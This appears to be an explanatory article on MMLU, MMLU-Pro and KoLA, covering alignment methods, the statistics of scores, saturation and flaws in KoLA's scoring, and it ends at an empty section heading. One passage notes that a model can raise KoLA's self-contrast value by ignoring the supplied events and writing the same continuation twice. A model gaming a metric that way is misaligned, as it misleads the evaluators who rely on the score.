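# Closed-set knowledge tests for aligned language models: MMLU, KoLA and what their scores show

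## Aligned models, closed-set tests and the qualities alignment is meant to produce

A closed-set knowledge test is a list of questions whose right answers are set in advance, and a language model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right. Two such tests, MMLU and KoLA, often appear in reports on chat assistants. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and KoLA is a set of tasks on world knowledge arranged in four levels.

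Chat assistants are aligned models, meaning that after learning to predict text, they were trained further to be helpful, honest and harmless. Answering exam questions correctly is at most a small part of that further training's purpose, so a knowledge score may be good evidence of what a model knows but poor evidence that its alignment training worked.

### From base model to aligned model

A language model is first trained as a base model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up a great deal of knowledge about the world this way, but it does not reliably learn to do what a user asks. Given a question, a base model tends to continue the text, whereas an aligned model tries to answer the question. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*, a survey of alignment methods, Wang, Zhong and colleagues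 (2023) describe a project that used this difference to judge how much instruction data a model needs.

Aligning a base model usually has two parts, instruction tuning and training on preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out an influential version of this process, which turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. For instruction tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained this way sees only the best answers and learns nothing about how they differ from slightly worse ones.

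Training on preferences adds the missing comparison between answers. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number, its reward. The predicted probability that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards and σ is a function that converts any difference to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if A's reward is one point higher, it is about 0.73. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned version.

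*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) describes two newer methods that shorten the procedure. Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Group relative policy optimization keeps a reward model but compares each answer's reward with the average for a batch of answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the additional network that older methods use as a baseline.

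Alignment can greatly increase users' satisfaction. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The thirteen thousand demonstrations used to fine-tune InstructGPT can add little to what the model learned from the internet, so most of this gain probably came from better use of existing knowledge.

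### Closed-set and open-ended tests

Wang and colleagues divide tests for aligned models into two families. In a closed-set test, such as a multiple-choice exam, the possible answers are "predefined and limited to a finite set". In an open-ended test, the model receives a question or conversation topic that has no fixed reference answer.

A closed-set item might ask which organ produces insulin and offer the liver, the pancreas, the kidney and the spleen. A short program can mark the answer by checking one letter against the key. An open-ended item might ask for five ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for one's career, an example the InstructGPT paper gives of what OpenAI's customers wanted from its models. Usually a person or another language model judges such items by reading two answers and picking the better one, and the result is reported as a win rate. Judges don't always agree, and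 the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

The survey by Wang and colleagues lists closed-set tests for reasoning, coding and general knowledge. The reasoning tests include GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic problems, and the coding tests include HumanEval, which uses test cases to check whether a Python program works. The general knowledge tests are MMLU, four Chinese counterparts and KoLA, which the survey covers in a single sentence.

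*KoLA* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits the definition loosely. Of its 19 tasks, 17 have reference answers, but many of these require the model to supply a name or phrase rather than choose from a set of options. In the other two, the model continues a narrative, and software rather than a judge measures how closely its text resembles other versions, including a human-written one. A sensible continuation can therefore lose marks for differing from the reference. Coding tests also fit the definition poorly, since many different programs can pass the same checks. A more practical criterion is whether the standard for a correct answer exists before the model responds, so that marking needs no judge. By that criterion, MMLU is clearly closed-set, and so is most of KoLA.

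Later accounts make the same distinction under different names. Jiang contrasts "closed-ended" with open-ended tests, sorts the closed-ended ones under the same three subjects, and again lists MMLU first under general knowledge. That list does not include KoLA. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates tasks with "golden answers" from open-form instructions and also puts MMLU in the first group.

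The two families also differ in how closely they resemble ordinary use. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort a sample of customers' prompts. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, while about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, many of them easy to mark automatically. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to each resulting model in nearly four out of five comparisons. These figures describe one company's customers in the early 2020s, and the mix of uses has surely changed since, but they show that training on tasks with easily checked answers can leave a model well short of what its users want.

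### Helpful, honest and harmless

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual statement of alignment's aims. A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task, answers concisely, asks for details it lacks and steers a user away from a badly conceived request. An honest model gives accurate information, expresses the right degree of uncertainty and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless model avoids offence and discrimination, refuses to assist in dangerous acts and takes care where its advice could have serious consequences. The researchers call these criteria subtle and ambiguous, and they expect them to conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something that would hurt others.

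Ouyang and colleagues measured helpfulness mainly by which answers contractors preferred. They saw no direct way to measure honesty, because that would require comparing a model's statements with its "beliefs", which nobody could observe. They measured truthfulness instead, using how often the model invented information and how it performed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers. For harmlessness, they first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group. Contractors prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

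Of the qualities on this list, only accurate information relates directly to what a knowledge test measures. Separating knowledge, ability and propensity (what a model tends to do) shows how much such a test leaves out. For example, a model may have learned the lethal dose of a common drug. It may also be able to explain how the dose varies with body weight and what the drug does to the liver. And it may decline to discuss any of this with a user who seems to be planning self-harm.

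A multiple-choice question with the correct dose among four options would show whether a model knows the dose. It would reveal little about the model's ability to explain and nothing about how the model would treat that user. Two models that know the dose would get the same mark even if one of them gave it to anyone who asked. A cautious model that declined to answer would get no point, as if it did not know the answer.

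*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar separation by dividing the goals of alignment into carrying out human instructions, satisfying human preferences and respecting human values. It treats exam-style tests such as AGIEval, one of MMLU's counterparts, as checks on carrying out instructions, which it defines as producing narrowly correct results without any expectation of pleasing the user. It discusses TruthfulQA under preferences, and tests built around helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness under values.

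### Why give knowledge tests to aligned models

One reason to give aligned models closed-set tests is to check whether alignment training has damaged their abilities. The training changes the same parameters in which the base model stores what it has learned, so it could unintentionally weaken other abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. The early evidence was mixed. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. But Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported that their large preference-trained models beat plain language models on virtually all tests of ability. Since the outcome varies with the model and the method, developers have good reason to check each time.

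The other reason is to use the score as a proxy for a model's overall quality. Wang and colleagues come close to this when they present both closed-set and open-ended tests as ways to evaluate "alignment quality", though they add that the closed-set tests focus on skills and knowledge. Yu and colleagues hope that KoLA will help practitioners choose between models. A reader who picks the assistant with the higher MMLU score is relying on the same idea.

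A developer who uses a closed-set test only to check whether alignment training damaged a model is making a much weaker claim. The check requires testing the model before and after that training, with the same questions under comparable conditions, and the test must be sensitive enough to detect a loss. Passing doesn't show that the model is helpful, honest or harmless, since a base model with no alignment training would also pass, having lost nothing.

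The score can stand in for quality only if models that know more also tend to be more helpful, more honest and less harmful. This correlation across models could hold for some of these qualities and not others. One KoLA result seems to support it. Among 28 models, an InstructGPT with roughly 6.7 billion parameters ranked tenth on memorised facts, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 ranked 27th, which matches the contractors' preference for even the smallest InstructGPT over GPT-3. But a base model loses marks on facts it has stored if it continues the text instead of answering, so the gap may reflect instruction-following more than knowledge.

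Jiang and colleagues conclude that neither exams nor open-form tests give a comprehensive picture of progress in alignment. Exams are cheap to run at scale, but they are mostly multiple-choice, so they cannot assess what a model writes. Open-form tests come closer to measuring what people want, but they need human judges or a strong commercial model, which keeps them small.

### Chance level, standard error, rank correlation and calibration

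Chance level is the average score from blind guessing. With four options it is 25%, so a score of 25% is no evidence that a model knows anything. Guessing also inflates higher scores. A model that knows half the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will score about 62.5%, the 50% it knows plus a quarter of the remainder. Chance level is close to zero when a model has to supply a name without any options, so the same percentage can mean different things on different tests.

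The standard error of an accuracy is how far the score would typically move if the makers had drawn a different sample of similar questions. For accuracy p on n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs roughly from 72% to 88%. With 10,000 questions, the standard error shrinks to 0.4 points. KoLA's three tasks on concepts use accuracy and have 100 questions each, so a gap of a few points between two models on one of them could easily be due to chance. When both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, comparing them directly is somewhat more precise than their separate standard errors imply.

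Rank correlation describes how similarly two measures rank models. Spearman's coefficient, the usual version, runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on a knowledge test and 2, 1, 3, 4 on a test of helpfulness. The squared differences add up to 2 and the coefficient is 0.8. Chance alone would produce a coefficient at least that high one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders of four models give 0.8 or more. Yu and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.79 between size and rank on memorised facts among models without instruction tuning or alignment.

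Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Askell and colleagues give the example of a calibrated model that is correct 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. If only 60 of 100 such answers are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points. A model can have either calibration or accuracy without the other. One that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time is well calibrated, even though its answers reflect no knowledge. Another that gets 90% of answers right but always reports certainty is accurate, but it misleads its users about the other 10%.

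## MMLU: what it asks and how scores have risen

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, or Massive Multitask Language Understanding, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. They built the test because models were reaching human level on existing ones too quickly. The best models took about a year to do so on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, and about a year on SuperGLUE, its harder successor. Scores were also rising quickly towards human level on newer tests of common sense, which cover abilities that almost every child has. These models were trained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but hardly any test covered the specialised knowledge in those texts.

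Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure the knowledge a model acquires in pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Earlier tests usually came with many training questions in the same format as the exam, but MMLU has very few because they wanted something closer to how people learn a subject, by reading about it and then taking an exam. They did not set out to measure alignment, and none of the main models in their first experiments had been trained on human preferences. In the paper's discussion, they do describe high scores on law and on a subject named Moral Scenarios as crucial for future systems that are to be aligned with human values. This makes such knowledge a precondition of alignment, but it does not mean that the score measures alignment.

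### Subjects and questions

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. The sources included practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam, undergraduate course material, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. The 57 subjects fall into the humanities, the social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and a group called "other", which includes medicine, accounting, marketing and nutrition. Some topics appear at more than one level. High School Psychology resembles the Advanced Placement exam that American teenagers take, while Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for the exam psychologists take to enter practice.

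Hendrycks and colleagues give the total as 15,908 questions. Five per subject form a development set, which supplies the solved examples for the prompt. Another 1,540 form a validation set, for adjusting a model's settings, and the remaining 14,079 are the test set, which produces the published score. (The parts add up to 15,904, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

Each subject has at least 100 test questions, but some have many more, and larger subjects count more toward the overall score. In *MMLU-Pro*, a harder successor to the test, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) sorted MMLU's questions into 14 broader fields. Philosophy and law together made up 27% of the questions, and engineering made up 1%. A model that improved by 20 points in law alone would gain about 2.5 points overall, while the same improvement in engineering would add 0.2.

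### One question in the original format

A prompt in the original five-shot format opens with a line such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school mathematics," followed by five solved questions. One solved question in the paper's illustration asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100. It gives the options 75, 76, 22 and 23, followed by "Answer: B".

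The scored question comes next. In the illustration, four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the model has to find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The prompt ends with "Answer:" and leaves the letter blank.

A person would convert 42 baps into 70 yaps, then 70 yaps into 40 daps, and choose C. The model computes a probability for every possible next token without writing out these steps, and the tester takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer. If C gets 0.4 and the other letters get 0.2 each, the model earns the same point as if C had got 0.99. Laboratories have since adopted other ways of reading an answer, which can change the score.

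Mathematics of this kind is only one part of the test. A question in Professional Medicine describes a man whose blood calcium is low after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged blood vessel explains it. One in Professional Law asks whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages after he ignores a "no salesmen" sign and is injured by explosives buried in the driveway. Both require the model to apply knowledge to a case, so "knowledge test" is a slightly narrow name for MMLU, even in its original form.

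### Baselines and first results

Random guessing gives 25%. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers without specialist training scored 34.5%. The usual figure for experts, 89.8%, is an estimate, since no group of experts ever took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the real exams behind the questions, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made what they call an educated guess.

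The expert baseline of 89.8% therefore represents an imaginary panel with a top candidate for every subject, and part of it is not based on data. No single person would come close to that score across law, medicine, abstract algebra and the other subjects. A model that scores higher has beaten a rough estimate, which the decimal place makes look more precise than it is.

The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. Three smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing. Without the solved examples, the largest model scored only about 37.7%.

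UnifiedQA did better, at 48.9%, with only 11 billion parameters. Its developers had fine-tuned it on other question-answering datasets, but not on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that both fine-tuning and size help. The two models also differed in their pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Still, it was an early sign that an MMLU score might reflect more than the knowledge a model picked up in pretraining.

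Both models' scores varied widely by subject. GPT-3 got 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry, and UnifiedQA reached 82.5% in marketing. GPT-3 also did better in college medicine (47.4%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%), although people usually learn elementary mathematics first. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the model learned facts more easily than procedures. GPT-3 could complete the acronym for the order of arithmetical operations, but it continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

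Besides struggling with calculation, models scored close to chance in professional law and on moral questions. The researchers tried to improve the law score with a much smaller model, RoBERTa. Fine-tuning it on about 2,000 extra law questions brought its accuracy to 32.8%, and further pretraining on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised that to only 36.1%. They doubted that larger models alone would solve the test, partly because little text exists on the more obscure subjects.

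### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Those doubts soon proved wrong. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, almost twice GPT-3's result from two and a half years before. Progress then nearly stopped, and according to Wang, Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude and the largest Llama 3 all scored between 86% and 87% in the first half of 2024. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4o, gained more than ten points on a test of competition mathematics but only about one on MMLU.

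By then, the prompting method affected scores about as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when it answered directly and 88.7% when it first wrote out its reasoning (chain of thought). The higher score is about a point below the expert estimate.

By 2026 at least one leading laboratory, Anthropic, had moved from the English test to multilingual versions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September of that year, has a section on Global MMLU but none on English MMLU. Global MMLU extends the test to 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on it, Claude Fable 5 93.6%, Claude Opus 5 92.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 89.0%. Two earlier Anthropic cards, one available by January 2026 and the other by February, have sections on MMMLU, a multilingual version that OpenAI released in 2024.

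| Date | Model | Score | Version and method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 43.9% | English, five solved examples | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| 2020 | UnifiedQA (11 billion parameters) | 48.9% | English, after training on other question sets | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | English | Wang, Ma and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% | English, with written reasoning | Wang, Ma and colleagues |
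| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0% | Global MMLU, average of 42 languages, with reasoning | Anthropic |

The last row is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because both the languages and the method changed. Models tend to do best in English, which suggests that Fable 5.1 would probably score at least as high on the original MMLU. An average over 42 languages can also hide a large gap between languages such as French and Yoruba. Translated MMLU questions keep much of their American content, such as US history and US bar exam law. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 scored 93.0% on MILU, a separate test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

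Model launches no longer always lead with knowledge exam scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, leads with results in research-level mathematics, interactive puzzles and the exploitation of software flaws.

### When a test stops separating the best models

Saturation is the usual explanation for this loss of interest. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines saturation in 60 language model tests, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMMLU and Global MMLU. It defines a test as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level that seems attainable. If the top models score about the same but well below that level, the test has stagnated rather than saturated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

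Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap. For a score s on n questions, they estimate the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/√n). They combine the two models' errors into a standard error for the difference, SE, and divide the gap by it to get R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE. The index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

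For example, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The gap was one point and the standard error of the difference was 3.4 points, so R is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92. TruthfulQA had a gap of 6.7 points and an index of 0.55, which counts as moderate.

Of the 60 tests, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share rose from 42.9% among tests less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from keeping the questions private, but only four of the tests had private questions. Open-ended tests were no less saturated than closed-ended ones. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which could explain most of the difference.

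The index divides by the square root of n, whereas the ordinary standard error formula given earlier divides by n inside the square root. For a score of 88% on MMLU's 14,079 test questions, the ordinary standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12/14,079), or about 0.27 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87.5% to 88.5%. The index's standard error is 3.0 points, the same as the ordinary formula would give for a test with only about 119 questions.

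If the best model scores 89% and the fifth-best 87%, the index is 0.80, or high saturation. With the ordinary standard error it would be close to zero, and MMLU would count as a test that still separates the best models very well. Akhtar and colleagues took the square root so that a few enormous tests wouldn't look unsaturated merely because of their size. Without it, the ranking of the 60 tests stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the tests kept the same label. The choice also affects one of their main findings, that larger tests are less saturated. For any given gap, the index still falls as n rises, so that result is partly built into the formula.

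MMLU has enough questions that a two-point gap between models would be far larger than the sampling error. But scores also depend on the prompt. When Wang, Ma and colleagues gave models the same questions with 24 different but reasonable prompts, scores typically varied by four or five points, and by about 11 at most. A lead of one or two points is therefore a poor reason to prefer one assistant to another if their laboratories used different prompts. Some of the answer keys are also wrong, which limits how high a model can score by answering correctly.

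Developers who compare a model's MMLU scores before and after alignment training, to check for damage, avoid this problem because they can use the same prompt both times. A loss of even two points would then be distinguishable from sampling error, however close the leading models' scores are. Saturation therefore weakens MMLU more as a way to choose between the best assistants than as a check for this damage.

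Bunched scores can also mean that models have mastered the task, which is good news if the test is valid. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in a short summary also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, consider saturation most harmful on tests with known flaws, where it can create false confidence that models have an ability. MMLU carries this risk because its answer keys contain errors.

### MMLU-Pro: ten options and harder questions

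Wang, Ma and colleagues designed MMLU-Pro to spread the scores out again. They first ran eight small models on MMLU and discarded every question that more than four of them answered correctly. This removed 5,886 questions, or 42% of the set. It eliminated more than half of the history, business and psychology questions, but only 16% of the mathematics questions.

They then added problems from a science and engineering website and from two collections of university-level problems, TheoremQA and SciBench. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, with the aim of bringing each question up to ten options. Since some of these might be correct by accident, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged suspicious ones and human experts decided which to remove. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, and 83% of them have ten options. The new material is concentrated in technical fields. It makes up 93% of engineering,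 for example, while law, history, health and philosophy still consist entirely of MMLU questions.

Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, dropped from 88.7% to 72.6%, and GPT-4 Turbo from 86.5% to 63.7%, so the gap between them grew from about two points to nine. Changing the prompt moved scores by around two points on MMLU-Pro, compared with four or five on MMLU. These results date from mid-2024 and are weak evidence about current models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has no section on MMLU-Pro.

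Fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of the fall. If GPT-4o either knew an answer or guessed blindly, a score of 88.7% with four options would mean it knew about 85% of the answers. With ten options and equally difficult questions, it would still have scored about 86%. The other 14 points or so must come from harder questions and from wrong options that are harder to rule out.

Much of MMLU-Pro's added difficulty lies in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 19.1 points higher on MMLU-Pro when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 1.5 points higher on MMLU. Experts who examined 120 of its mistakes on MMLU-Pro attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge of the field and 12% to miscalculation. MMLU-Pro therefore separated the models of 2024 better than MMLU did partly because it depends more on reasoning. A model that beats another on MMLU-Pro may just be better at working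 through problems whose facts both models know.

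## KoLA: four levels of knowledge, old and new facts

A low score on MMLU or MMLU-Pro does not show whether a model lacks the facts or fails to reason with them. Yu and colleagues designed KoLA (Knowledge-oriented LLM Assessment, where LLM stands for large language model) to test such abilities separately. They wrote or adapted 19 English tasks about entities, concepts and events, rather than covering many school and professional subjects, and sorted the tasks into four levels. They also planned to add new questions every three months to test models on facts too recent to be in their training data.

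### The four levels

KoLA's levels come from Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that orders mental work from remembering to creating. Yu and colleagues kept four of its processes, which they call memorization, understanding, applying and creating.

The three Memorization tasks test recall of single facts. Most of the facts come from Wikidata, a public database of statements about people, places and things. A template turns each fact into a question, such as "Which country does White Hall Township belong to?" (answer: the United States of America). The model gets no answer options and no text to consult.

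The eight understanding tasks test whether a model can find knowledge in a text. In one, the model reads a sentence about a driver who won a pole position at Winchester Speedway, then picks from a list of ten concepts the one that best fits the speedway in that context. The only answer marked correct is "Racecourse", although "RaceTrack" is also on the list and many people would think it the better word for a stock-car circuit. Other tasks at this level require structured output, such as a list of every relation between the numbered entities in a document.

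The six tasks at the Applying level mostly require a model to combine several facts. One question is when the first large winter carnival took place in the city where the radio station CIMI-FM is licensed to broadcast. Answering it requires two facts, that the station is licensed to broadcast in Quebec City and that the city held its first large winter carnival in 1894.

In the two creating tasks, the model continues a story. One passage describes the arrest of Freddie Gray in Baltimore in 2015, his death from injuries suffered in custody, and the suspension of six police officers. In the human-written continuation, the state's attorney announces charges against the officers. Many other continuations would be reasonable, so this level isn't closed-set. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate these alternatives.

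### Old facts and new facts

Fifteen of the tasks draw on Wikipedia, which Yu and colleagues assume was in every model's training data. If so, differences in recall should show how well each model learned from the same text. The assumption was reasonable for the models of 2023. But the memorization facts are tied to a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, so a model trained on more recent text could lose marks on facts that have since changed, such as where someone works.

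One memorization task uses 100 of the 2,000 entities that Wikipedia mentions most often, and another uses 100 of the 2,000 it mentions least. Yu and colleagues expected the rare entities to be harder, but 16 of the 28 models in the second season scored higher on them. The questions about rare entities may have been easier. For example, a model can guess which country White Hall Township is in from the word "township", even if its training data didn't cover the place.

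The other four tasks, one at each level, use articles from roughly the 90 days before each round of testing, or "season". The first season used 250 news articles and 250 works of fiction, including fan fiction, published between 15 January and 14 April 2023. Software extracted about 23,100 possible facts from these texts, and human annotators checked whether each was correct and whether anyone could have known it before the season began.

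About 2,700 of the facts were correct, but only 459 of those were new. Even a recent article consists mostly of old information, such as a footballer's nationality. Annotators also found it hard to tell old facts from new ones. Their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Only the memorization level limits its recent questions to facts that nobody could have inferred from earlier sources. At the applying level, a question can combine a new text with an old fact. In one example, the model is given a 2023 news report about a rocket built by Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin. The report mentions a daily newspaper that Bezos owns, with its name hidden, and the model must name the newspaper's home country. Bezos bought the *Washington Post* in 2013, so a model could answer correctly without knowing anything about 2023.

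The new memorization task has a different problem, which is that a model that finished training before an event cannot have memorised it. It can answer correctly only by inferring the fact from older knowledge, by guessing, or by using a search tool. Guessing can work well on questions such as whether Lionel Messi will still play for Paris Saint-Germain, a sample question whose answer is "No". A high score on this task is therefore poor evidence of good memory, though it may indicate that a developer has updated a model or connected it to a search engine. Yu and colleagues list detecting such changes among the purposes of the new data.

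Fresh articles also make contamination less likely, and so does keeping the test questions private. Yu and colleagues say that the test sets for 17 of the 19 tasks were not public. Developers received five sample questions per task and submitted their models for testing.

### How raw results become scores from 0 to 100

The tasks use different measures, so their raw results aren't directly comparable. The concept tasks use accuracy, the creating tasks use text similarity, and most others use F1. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that the model finds), using the formula F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). When GPT-4 extracted relations from Wikipedia documents, its precision was 35.5% and its recall was 29.2%, which gives an F1 of 32.0%.

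To put all tasks on one scale, Yu and colleagues first convert each raw result into a z-score, which measures how far a model is above or below the average:

z = (x − μ)/σ

Here x is the model's raw result on a task, μ is the mean for all models, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results are spread. They then stretch the z-scores to a range from 0 to 100:

s = 100 × (z − z_min)/(z_max − z_min)

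The minimum and maximum in this second formula are the lowest and highest z-scores of any model on any task, so a single extreme result can set the top or bottom of the scale for every model.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, take two tasks. On the recall task, they score 30, 20 and 10. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 8.16, so A's z-score is (30 − 20)/8.16, or 1.22. On the relations task, A scores 30 while B and C score 0. The mean is 10, the standard deviation is 14.14, and A's z-score is 1.41.

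| Model | Recall: raw | Recall: z | Recall: final | Relations: raw | Relations: z | Relations: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1.22 | 92.8 | 30 | 1.41 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 46.4 | 0 | −0.71 | 19.6 |
| C | 10 | −1.22 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | 19.6 |

Model A scores 30 on both the relations and recall tasks. Its relations result is scaled to 100 because it has the highest z-score in the table, while its recall result is scaled to 92.8. Models B and C got nothing right on relations but each receive a scaled score of 19.6, and model C receives 0 for a recall result of 10.

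The scores also depend on which models are included. If a stronger model with raw results of 40 and 30 replaces C, A's final score falls from 92.8 to 53.6 on recall and from 100 to 80.4 on relations, even though A's answers are the same.

The real scores follow the same pattern. In the second season, GPT-4 set the top of the scale on relation extraction from Wikipedia documents, where its F1 of 32.0% became 100. A model that found no correct relations on that task received 25.0. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model with 11 billion parameters, set the bottom of the scale on continuing recent stories. Its score of 0 means only that its z-score was the lowest in the table.

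Old and new tasks of the same kind share a mean and standard deviation, so that a gap between them can show up in the final scores. As a result, a model's score can change between seasons even when its performance doesn't. GPT-4's score for frequently mentioned entities rose from 50.1 in the first season to 64.3 in the second, although its F1 was 24.2% in both. The recent facts in the second season were harder for most of the stronger models, which lowered the shared mean and raised GPT-4's score on the old facts, and the bottom of the scale also moved.

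To rank models overall, Yu and colleagues average the standardised scores within each level and then average the four levels. This stops the eight understanding tasks from dominating, but it gives each of the two creating tasks four times the weight of an understanding task. A quarter of the overall score therefore comes from the creating level, which is not closed-set.

These scores can rank the models within one season, but they cannot show whether a model has improved or how much it knows. To check whether alignment training damaged a model's knowledge, a developer should instead compare the raw results, which Yu and colleagues also publish.

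### Measuring invented facts with self-contrast

Language models often make up events when they continue a true story. To detect this without human judges, Yu and colleagues have each model write two continuations of the same passage. For the first, T, the model sees only the passage. For the second, Tₖ, it also gets a list of the events in the human-written continuation, R. They then compare all three texts:

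x = [∂(T, R) + ∂(T, Tₖ) + ∂(Tₖ, R)]/3

The function ∂ measures similarity with Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. "The king fled the city" and "The king left the burning city" share the four words "the king the city". The two texts have 11 words in total, so their similarity is 2 × 4/11, or 0.73. Rouge-L does not count "fled" and "left" as a match, although they mean much the same here.

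The term ∂(T, Tₖ) is the self-contrast measure, which compares the stories a model writes with and without the list of events. If they are similar, the model's guesses about what happened were probably close to the truth; otherwise, it may have invented things. In an example about a battle in which the medieval rebel leader Simon de Montfort died, the free continuation contains a negotiation that is not in the human version. Because the same model writes both texts, they are likely to share a writing style, so style is less likely to affect their similarity.

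Yu and colleagues tested self-contrast against human ratings. Fourteen annotators gave text from 21 models about 4,200 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for overall quality and for faithfulness (the absence of invented facts). Self-contrast had a rank correlation of 0.61 with faithfulness. Removing it from the formula reduced the correlation between the total score and rated quality by 32% in relative terms.

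Yu and colleagues publish average ratings and self-contrast values for all 21 models, but the rank correlation between these averages is close to zero. The coefficient of 0.61 may come from a different calculation, perhaps on individual passages, but they do not explain how to reproduce it. Surprisingly, the annotators also rated two base models, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, above GPT-4 for overall quality, with an average of 3.25 compared with 2.75.

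A model can also get a high self-contrast value by ignoring the list of events and writing the same thing twice, which is partly why Yu and colleagues included the other two terms. On recent stories in the second season, the smaller GPT-3 had the highest self-contrast value of all 28 models at 47.3, followed by BLOOM at 46.9. GPT-4 had 25.9. Many of the base models' high values probably come from ignoring the list.

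The published scores do not match the published formula either. They fit a version that subtracts ∂(T, Tₖ) instead of adding it, so a model loses points when its two continuations are alike. With addition, BLOOM would have narrowly beaten GPT-4 on recent stories, and FLAN-T5 would not have come last. In the published results, GPT-4 has 58.9 and BLOOM has 21.4. Yu and colleagues give no reason for the change, and it is unclear which version the 32% figure describes. Until someone resolves this, the creating scores are weak evidence about how often a model makes things up.

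### The second season, September 2023

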